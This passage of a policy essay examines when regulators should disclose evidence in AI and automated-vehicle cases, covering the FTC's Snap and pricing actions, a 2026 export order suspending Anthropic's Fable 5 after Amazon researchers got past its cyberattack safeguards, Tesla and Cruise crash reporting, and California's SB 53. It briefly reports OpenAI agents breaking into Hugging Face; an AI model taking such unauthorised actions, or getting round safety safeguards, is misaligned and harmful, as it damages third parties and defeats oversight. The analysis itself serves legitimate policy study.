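Some of this kind of evidence is still obtainable. In 2025 a reporter used a records request to get about 200 complaints about major AI companies from the FTC's database. She described them in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. They ranged from billing disputes to a grieving parent's account of an obscene remark by ChatGPT. Some people who complained about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had confused it with cryptocurrency services. Nobody has verified the complaints, but readers who see them can at least judge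 how much they prove. Readers could have done the same in 2023 if FTC staff had published a count of complaints by type and said how many they had followed up.

An agency has good reason to withdraw a claim that turns out to be wrong, but it could leave the old text online with a note on what changed and why. The FTC under President Biden did part of this when it put warning labels on earlier guidance it disagreed with. An unnamed FTC source told Wired that the later removals might breach federal laws on records and open data.

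### The analyses nobody has seen

People know about the DWP's 2024 analysis because someone won its release, and it made the news because it showed bias. Cases that become known this way don't reliably show how often official analyses are wrong.

Suppose government bodies hold 100 unpublished analyses, and 10 are seriously flawed. Campaigners request the ones they suspect and obtain 8 flawed analyses and 12 sound ones. Newspapers report all 8 flawed analyses but only 2 of the sound ones, because a correct analysis is rarely news. The public hears of 10 analyses, 8 of them flawed, and may conclude that 80% of all the analyses are flawed when the true figure is 10%.

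The bias can also make the government look more reliable than it is. If officials fight hardest to hide their worst work, the 20 analyses that campaigners obtain might include only one bad one. Currie and Spring's study suggests how little anyone knows about this. Among the 51 requests, the DWP released only one document that tested a system for bias, and none about its data-matching services. The study covers only requests made through one website.

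Voluntary publication has a similar problem because the agency chooses what to release. Outside researchers criticised the American testing centre's published evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but they cannot criticise evaluations the centre never mentions. The DWP's 2025 tables are probably more representative than a single leaked document, because the department had promised Parliament regular publication before it knew the results. The tables contain some bad results, some reassuring ones and at least one doubtful interpretation.

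An auditor could better estimate how often unpublished analyses contain serious mistakes by choosing 20 at random, asking statisticians to rerun them, and publishing the number with such mistakes. But finding serious mistakes in two of the 20 would be consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%, so the auditor would have to repeat the exercise for several years.

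## Whether disclosure harms investigations and secrecy harms the accused

A regulator can do damage by releasing even a sound analysis at the wrong time. A company under investigation may hide documents if the regulator publishes too early. But if the regulator accuses the company and withholds the evidence, customers may leave before the company knows what it has to answer. American agencies were arguing about this long before AI.

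### Cranberries and baby sleepers

Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that some of that year's cranberries contained a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Shoppers could not tell which berries were contaminated, and sales collapsed. Most of the crop proved to be clean, and the government later compensated growers.

In a 1973 *Harvard Law Review* article, the law professor Ernest Gellhorn worried that an agency can punish a company with a press release, without the hearing required before a fine, and that courts can rarely undo the harm. The same year, the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued non-binding recommendations on such publicity. Agencies were advised to publicise investigations only when people needed a prompt warning, to tell the company beforehand where they could, and to correct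 their mistakes.

Congress had already put similar protections into law for the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires the commission to notify a manufacturer and let it comment before publishing information that identifies it. The notice period is normally at least 15 days (it was 30 until 2008), but the commission can shorten it to protect public health and safety. The commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that these protections apply even when someone requests the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

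Notice gives a company time to point out a mistake, but it also delays the warning. If a chatbot gives a hospital's patients 500 dangerous answers a month, a 15-day wait means about 250 more. Even a rule with an exception for safety can keep people from learning about a danger. In April 2019 the commission and Fisher-Price warned parents about ten infant deaths in the Rock 'n Play sleeper. Consumer Reports then linked the product to at least 32 deaths, using data that the commission had mistakenly released with manufacturers' names included. A week after the first warning, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers.

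Section 6(b) does not bind the FTC, which can name a company without giving it 15 days to comment.

### What the public learned about Snap

The FTC's January 2025 announcement about Snap's My AI chatbot was three paragraphs long. The FTC said staff had been checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement and had then looked into other possible violations. It did not describe any conversations, say how many teenagers were affected, or name a feature they should avoid. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) suggests that the agency probably wanted to alert minors and their parents. If so, the announcement did not tell them what to do.

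The commissioners approved the statement 3–0, and the FTC recorded the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, as absent. Ferguson called the closed meeting "farcical". The same day, he complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the commissioners had received at least one matter on the agenda less than a week before the vote. He did not say whether this included the Snap complaint. President Trump's inauguration was four days away, and the agency had voted on more than 30 matters since New Year's Day.

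Snap replied that the FTC's complaint was based on inaccuracies and failed to identify "any tangible harm", according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*. Asianet Newsable reported that Snap's shares fell, but investors were also reacting to uncertainty about a ban on its rival TikTok, so it is unclear how much of the fall the FTC caused.

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC on January 20. He had promised a fuller statement of his objections if the Justice Department filed the complaint, but the department does not appear to have filed it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Snap and six other companies to explain how they check whether their companion chatbots harm children. Ferguson evidently thought the subject deserved study, even though he had opposed the complaint. But nobody has proved or withdrawn the original accusation.

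The FTC could have avoided this by following its normal practice and announcing the complaint once it was filed in court. If it thought teenagers could not wait for that, it needed to tell them more.

### Early findings on surveillance pricing

The day after the Snap announcement, FTC staff published early findings from their study of surveillance pricing. In July 2024, the agency had ordered eight companies to supply information, and the findings drew on documents from six of them. Staff gave the hypothetical example of software that could put more expensive baby thermometers at the top of a new parent's search results. The FTC (2025) did not claim that any shop had done this.

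As a precaution, staff combined or anonymised what the companies had told them, blacked out references to company documents, and wrote that they were not suggesting that anyone had broken the law. They also reported that some companies denied that their tools set individual prices. But they named the six companies in a footnote, so a reader could still associate them with the practice.

The staff compared their summaries to the early drafts that scientists circulate for comment, and argued that the technology was moving too fast to wait for a final report. Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, on the pricing study, that an agency with the power to demand documents should not behave like an academic department. He objected that the staff were still gathering facts on the questions they were writing about, and that releasing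 one damaging document might hurt a company before it had handed over the others that put it in context.

That is a reasonable objection to publishing half of a company's records. It applies less well to these summaries, which contained so little about any one company that it is hard to see what a reader could have learned to hide. Ferguson also predicted that companies would become less willing to cooperate, but he gave no example of one that had. The precautions also meant that outsiders saw only hypothetical cases and could not check whether the staff had understood the documents.

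They soon lost the chance to comment as well. Ferguson closed the FTC's request for public comments less than a week after it opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). When Boston 25 News asked whether the study itself had ended, the agency would not say.

The agency kept working on the subject after the early release. In August 2026 it proposed a policy on companies that use personal data to set prices without clearly telling customers, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026).

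In a related case, the FTC's silence did not protect Instacart, a grocery delivery company. Its shares fell sharply in December 2025 after Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating the company's pricing, according to RTTNews' *Instacart Shares Slide After Report Of FTC Probe Into AI Pricing Practices*. The agency declined to confirm the investigation but said that press reports about Instacart's pricing troubled it. Investors therefore had a leak and a hint from the regulator but no evidence. Instacart announced within days that it would end its price tests, so the leak does not seem to have harmed the FTC's work much.

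### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The best-documented AI case involves an order as well as an accusation. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

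Both sides agree on how it started. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11 and added that other companies' models worried him too, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded.

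By the government's account, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or take the model down (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Fox also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities.

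Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and the company later said it had added about 50 more. One was a telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

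By Anthropic's account, it never got a proper explanation. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. Another source denied to Fox Business that anyone had refused to fix a problem, and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company had given the government access to test the safeguards before the release.

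Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company had read a report that it believed was behind the order. It thought the software flaws described there were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer can make perfect safeguards, and that withdrawing a model over a narrow gap would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

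Some of this conflict may come from different ideas of what counts as telling a company about a problem. An official might think that "someone has got past your safeguards" is enough for a responsible company to act on, while an engineer who has to repair the safeguards needs to know exactly what happened. But Sacks and Anthropic cannot both be right about whether Amodei refused to fix the problem. Notes of the calls, if anyone took them, might settle this.

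### What was in the letter

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could get hold of the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

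These reports conflict less than they seem to. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic therefore knew what kind of danger the government had in mind, how to apply for a licence, and that it could face criminal penalties, but it had no technical finding it could test.

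Officials call this an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A chip maker can obey by not shipping to the customer, even if it never learns what the customer did. Anthropic could also obey without an explanation by switching the models off, but it needed an explanation to fix them.

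The government may have had evidence that it could not share. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having already used the bypass. If they were right, their hurry was much more reasonable. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. When reporters hear of a suspicion but the accused company is not told, the company's reputation suffers and it has nothing specific to rebut.

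Outsiders had little evidence by which to judge the order. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the order seemed far out of proportion to what the Amazon researchers had found. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their opinion deserves some weight, but Anthropic had chosen to consult Moussouris, and neither she nor the signatories could assess intelligence the government had not disclosed.

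The legal case was also hard to judge without the evidence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought that export law gave the government a plausible basis for some kind of order, but that a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. But a lawsuit filed on June 23 argued that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is not an export, and a judge could decide that without knowing anything about the bypass.

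### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington within two days. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made further changes.

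On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that safeguards were now in place, but it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models, as DW reported. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

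Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account than the company's first statement. It says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It also discloses that Fable 5 had once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned on June 12. The company found that every other model it tested could do this too. A new safeguard blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests.

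Anthropic says that the government's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is somewhat at odds with the official's remark that the company's first changes were not good enough, although strong safeguards can still have a gap. Without the testers' report, readers have to choose between the company's account of the government's opinion and an anonymous official's word.

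It is also unclear when the government ran its tests. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Neither official gave a date. Tests before June 12 would help justify the order, whereas later tests could justify only keeping it in force. The government could disclose the date without helping any attacker.

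Most of the harm to Anthropic came from the order itself, since the models would have gone offline even if the government had published all its evidence. Secrecy probably prolonged the shutdown, because the company at first had to guess which report it was answering, but it is impossible to know by how much. Customers were also harmed. A British member of parliament said that British hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5, and that they could not tell whether the model had put them at risk or when it would return.

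### The senators' questions

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about the case (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but complained that even a justified intervention can do harm if the standards behind it are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

The senators asked how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how they distinguish an isolated gap in its safeguards from an ability that nobody should have. They asked whether a company gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials record informal demands for changes from companies, so that public records laws still apply. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, but did not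 ask the government to publish the bypass.

Much of the letter is about competition with China. The senators argued that customers will turn to Chinese models if the US government can switch off American ones without warning, and pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order. The price rise is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. But a hospital that had built its software around Fable 5 would have good reason to look for a second supplier.

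None of the officials responded immediately to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. At the July hearing, Kessler had said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He could fairly argue that an emergency order has to be quick and that writing rules takes months. But the government could publish its criteria for emergency orders in advance without delaying any particular order.

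### Investigations that publicity has damaged

There is good evidence that people destroy documents when they learn of an investigation. In October 2001, after the Securities and Exchange Commission began investigating the energy company Enron, staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of documents. (The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because of faulty jury instructions.) But the commission had not published its evidence, so the staff were reacting to the existence of the investigation.

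An agency can also spoil its own case by voicing opinions about it in public. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit allowed the FTC to issue a factual press release about its complaint against Cinderella, a chain of career and finishing schools. Two years later, the same court threw out the FTC's order against the schools, partly because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case.

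Cases in which releasing evidence wrecked a regulator's investigation are much harder to find. Freedom-of-information lawsuits rarely produce any, because under Exemption 7 an agency only has to show that disclosure is reasonably likely to interfere with enforcement. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court let the National Labor Relations Board withhold witness statements before a hearing because employers might pressure the witnesses. That prediction was sensible, but when an agency wins such a case, the records stay secret and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

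No official appears to have shown that disclosure damaged the Snap, pricing or Anthropic investigations. This is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because the FTC released very little in the first two cases, and an agency that lost a case because of a leak might prefer not to say so. The European experience is more reassuring. The European Commission has given companies accused of joining cartels access to the file since the 1980s, and it still fines them regularly. It gives them access after it has gathered and copied the evidence, when they can no longer destroy it.

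The risk that a company will destroy important evidence is highest while the company still holds it. In the Anthropic case, the government already had the Amazon report. Anthropic could have changed the model so that nobody could repeat the test, but officials could have guarded against this by recording their results and requiring Anthropic to keep the original version. Showing Anthropic the evidence also served the government's purpose, since only Anthropic could repair the safeguards.

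### What each side needs, and when

The accused company and the public need different things, and they need them at different times. For an ordinary investigation, a regulator could use a schedule like this:

| Stage | Accused company | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Only what it needs to answer questions | Nothing, unless people are in danger |
| Shortly before a public accusation | The finding and enough of the method to correct mistakes | Nothing |
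| Public accusation | The evidence behind it, without informants' names | The finding, the product and version, the kind of evidence, and the company's reply |
| Before a lasting penalty | The remaining evidence, including anything that helps its defence | The date of the decision |
| End of the case | The reasons for the decision | The reasons and the method, without details that are still dangerous |

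The company gets more detail than the public because it has to defend itself. It also gets most of that detail before the public does. But if customers can avoid a danger by acting at once, such as when a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines, the public should get a warning immediately, even if the company has had only an hour to comment.

In an emergency like the one officials believed they faced in June, the regulator has to act before it explains. The Commerce Department could have sent its letter at 5:21 p.m. and given a few Anthropic engineers the full technical finding the same evening. It could have told the public which models were affected, what the concern was (a gap in their safeguards against cyberattacks), whether its own testers had confirmed the gap, and when it would review the order. Anthropic published much of this that night, so the government kept little from attackers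 by staying silent.

Intelligence about a foreign group would be harder to share, because the details might expose a source. A judge or a reviewer with a security clearance could check it instead. Anthropic would still need to hear the accusation itself, so it could search its own records for signs of the group.

The Snap case needs a different remedy, because there the agency accused a company and then went quiet. A regulator that announces an accusation before filing a case could have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to file the case, publish its reasons or withdraw the accusation as publicly as it made it.

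## Whether companies share less when regulators publish

Much of the case for confidentiality depends on the prediction that companies that can refuse a regulator's request will do so more often if the regulator is going to publish what it gets. Ferguson made a similar prediction about the surveillance pricing study.

A developer deciding whether to let a government institute test a new model might expect to gain $3 million, mostly from free expert testing and official goodwill, and to spend $1 million on staff time. It would agree if the results stayed private. But if there were an even chance that the institute would publish something that cost the developer $6 million in lost sales, the expected cost would rise by $3 million to $4 million, and the developer would decline. A developer that expects a good result might welcome publication as free advertising. So publication would mostly drive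 away developers that expect bad results, whose models the institute most needs to see.

If the law requires developers to cooperate and refusing brings an expected penalty of $20 million, the first developer hands over its model too. But it still decides how much to put in its reports. Suppose an embarrassing detail would cost it $200,000 if published, and if it omits the detail, the regulator has a 5% chance of noticing and imposing a $1 million fine. Omitting the detail costs $50,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money leaves it out. Under a legal duty to cooperate, publication should therefore have little effect on the number of reports, but it may make them later and vaguer.

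The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in 1992, in a FOIA case about safety reports that a nuclear industry group gave voluntarily to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court gave voluntary information stronger protection from disclosure because suppliers could stop sending it. When companies were required to submit information, the court thought disclosure mainly threatened its quality. The judges reasoned mostly from incentives rather than from evidence of how companies behave.

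### Crash reports from automated cars

The longest record of company reporting on AI comes from cars. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions.

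Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a serious crash within five days if its system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

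In the order, NHTSA warns companies that it intends to publish most of what they send, and it gives no assurance that it will keep this information confidential. (Under *Argus Leader*, such an assurance may help a company keep information secret.) Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. In the narrative, they have to put brackets around the words they want to protect.

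NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. It dropped a one-day deadline for some reports, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Consumer Reports says companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The number of reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if every company stayed as candid as before.

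Companies can also respond to a duty by lobbying against it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Tesla opposed the order and that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap it. NHTSA kept the order.

### Late and incomplete reports

Publication has not stopped Tesla from filing crash reports, but Tesla has kept most of their useful content from the public. It files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Its share is high partly because people use its systems so much, and partly because its cars send back more data than many others, so it learns of more crashes. Tesla has claimed confidentiality for 99.9% of the narratives in its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. NHTSA has made withholding easy by removing whatever a company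 claims is confidential before it publishes the data, and reviewing the claims later, if at all.

Some details still become public. Lambert matches the place, vehicle and time in Tesla's reports with local news stories about fatal crashes. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) linked one report to a Tesla that had crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. But a system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, or even if an attempt to switch it on failed. Without the report's narrative, readers cannot tell whether the system or the driver was steering when the car left its lane. The same problem affects the two fatal crashes described in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes.

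Some crash reports have also been late, and others may be missing. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In a separate investigation into how Tesla's system copes with glare and fog, NHTSA investigators wrote that a limitation "could have led to under-reporting" of relevant crashes. Neither case shows that Tesla held reports back for fear of publicity.

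Publicity probably did play a part in what Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, withheld from regulators. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired found that its leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and another $500,000 in a deal with prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. We would expect this kind of omission from a company with an incentive to avoid bad publicity. But reporters were already covering the crash, so Cruise's leaders would have worried about their reputation even if NHTSA had never published a report.

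### The Washington Post's lawsuit

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA under FOIA in 2024 for the hidden fields, and Tesla joined the case to oppose their release. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla argued that competitors could work out how well each version of its system performed and how many crashes involved it. Drivers would want the same information when deciding whether to install an update.

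A federal judge in Washington mostly sided with Tesla in a ruling reported in April 2026. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) says the judge found that releasing the narratives and the hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown any harm from revealing whether a car was within its designed operating conditions. The ruling concerned Tesla's position in the market, and the judge did not have to decide whether Tesla would report less if it lost. Tesla could not lawfully have stopped reporting, because the reports are compulsory.

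The next month Tesla published some narratives anyway, withdrawing its confidentiality claims for all 17 crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In six of them the Tesla was standing still when someone else hit it. Two were more embarrassing, because a remote operator had driven the car into a fence or a barricade. Waymo, Zoox and other robotaxi companies had been publishing detailed narratives all along and continued to do so. Tesla's secrecy may have hurt its reputation, since critics could imagine that all 17 crashes were its fault.

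### Waymo's permit and Tesla's Dutch approval

Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in January 2022 over documents it had supplied to get a permit for its driverless cars. Someone had requested the documents under the state's public records law. Waymo blacked out parts, the requester objected, and Waymo agreed to release some of what it had hidden. The DMV said it would release the rest unless a court stopped it.

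In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Superior Court of California blocked the release of the hidden passages while the case continued. She thought Waymo was very likely to win, but she heard only Waymo's side, since the DMV did not oppose Waymo's request and the party seeking the information did not appear. Nobody told her of any urgent need for the information. The passages included how Waymo handles emergencies, which a fire department might want to know, though it could ask Waymo directly.

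Waymo warned that disclosure would have a "chilling effect across the industry", according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. It meant that companies might invest less in the technology, not that they would share less with regulators. A company that wanted to carry passengers in California had to apply for a permit and answer the DMV's questions anyway.

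Regulators sometimes keep a company's secrets even when the company badly needs their approval. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, and it has since urged the rest of the EU to do the same. A year before the approval, Tesla had asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a document about the system, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026). RDW says it withheld its evaluation on its own initiative, to protect Tesla's trade secrets, and that it relied on its own tests instead of Tesla's data. If it did rely on its own tests, it could probably publish at least its methods and overall results. Tesla could hardly have withdrawn in protest, because it would have lost its route into the European market.

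### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

Aviation is the usual example of a safety system that depends on confidentiality. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. The next year the FAA had NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, collect the reports instead. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

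NASA removes the names from the aviation safety reports it receives and publishes many of them in a searchable public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have still sent in well over a million reports. They evidently care more about being punished or identified than about publication. A regulator could therefore offer an AI company's engineers similar protection. Anonymity is harder to offer the companies themselves, because there are only a few leading developers and an account of an unusual incident may identify the company without naming it.

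Since 1996, Congress has required the FAA to withhold safety information that airlines supply voluntarily if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage companies from providing it. This gives legal force to the argument that companies share less when regulators publish, but it leaves the FAA to judge whether its own prediction is right.

Candid reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters at the airport in just over three years. The FAA had access to the data but had not acted on the pattern. Outsiders with the same data might have noticed the pattern, or they might have missed it among more than 900,000 flights.

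### California's sealed incident reports

California requires AI developers to report safety incidents but keeps the reports secret. SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot get the reports through a records request, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Officials may pass them to legislators, but parts may be removed first, according to CalMatters (2025).

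Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. If only two or three incidents occur in a year, the office will have to keep the summary very vague to hide which companies were involved.

SB 53 did not produce a report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A state official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That threshold is high; a developer's loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI and outside investigators published the details themselves, though they had no duty to report and no promise of secrecy. OpenAI may have had little choice, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the attack first.

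The case suggests that how the law defines an incident can matter more than what happens to the reports. OpenAI itself asked California that month to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A confidential report on the Hugging Face attack would still have been useful to the state, but the law did not require one.

### Testing agreements that companies can leave

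The argument that publishing makes companies less cooperative should be strongest for AI safety institutes, because they usually cannot fine a developer for refusing access, as the European Commission can. On May 5, 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The centre said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

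The Commerce Department then removed details of the agreements from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported the removal, citing Reuters. If a company had asked for the removal, that would suggest some developers dislike publicity even about their cooperation. But officials may have had their own reasons, and removing the details does not cancel the agreements.

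No laboratory is publicly known to have withdrawn access because a government institute published its test results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both companies kept working with them. Developers had also been slow to cooperate even before the British institute published any test results. Politico reported in April 2024 that several had not given it the early access they had promised.

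This record is less reassuring than it looks, because an institute that fears losing access may publish only what companies will tolerate. The American centre published a harsh evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those, so DeepSeek had no access to withdraw. A developer can also cooperate less without ending its agreement, and outsiders would see no change. It might deliver a model three days before release instead of the three weeks it used to allow, or stop supplying the version without safeguards.

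### How to test the prediction

A proper test would compare the number of submissions, how quickly they arrive and how much they contain before and after a regulator starts publishing. The number of reports alone can't show whether a company is sharing less. Suppose a robotaxi company reports 200 crashes over 100 million miles in the year before the regulator starts publishing, and 240 crashes over 160 million miles in the year after. The number of reports has risen by 20%, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per million miles. The cars may have become safer, or the company may be leaving crashes out.

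Police records could help to separate these explanations. If they show 50 reportable crashes in each year, and the company reported 45 in the first year and 36 in the second, its coverage fell from 90% to 72%. Something other than publication might have caused the drop, such as a fault in the company's data collection, so the researcher would also look at a similar company whose reports stayed private. If that company's coverage fell from 90% to 88%, publication may account for about 16 of the 18 percentage points.

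The researcher would measure speed by counting the days between the crash and the report, and detail by checking each narrative against the police file and any video. Cruise's reports would have done well on speed and badly on detail.

NHTSA's order does not allow a clean comparison, because companies have long known that the agency would publish their reports, and the 2025 changes altered both the deadlines and which crashes companies must report. Tesla's robotaxis offer a smaller test. Tesla was claiming confidentiality when it wrote its first 17 crash narratives, and it now writes new ones for public release. NHTSA has the originals, so it could check whether Tesla changed any wording before releasing them and whether the newer narratives leave out more.

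An AI safety institute could collect similar evidence by recording how many models each developer submits, how long before release, and with what level of access. It could then commit to publishing results in one area, such as bias, and keep results in another private for two years. If developers cut back access only in the first area, that would be the first good evidence from AI testing for the cooperation argument. But there are so few leading developers that one company's change of policy could decide the result.

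## Whether AI safety institutes should publish their model evaluations

Britain and the United States have both published government tests of AI models since 2024, but Britain has become more open about its results and the United States less so. The UK AI Security Institute at first withheld the names of the models it tested and now publishes results for named ones. Its American counterpart, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), published detailed reports on Chinese models until June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop. It has still released some reports since then, and these help show which details are worth keeping secret.

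### From colours to named models

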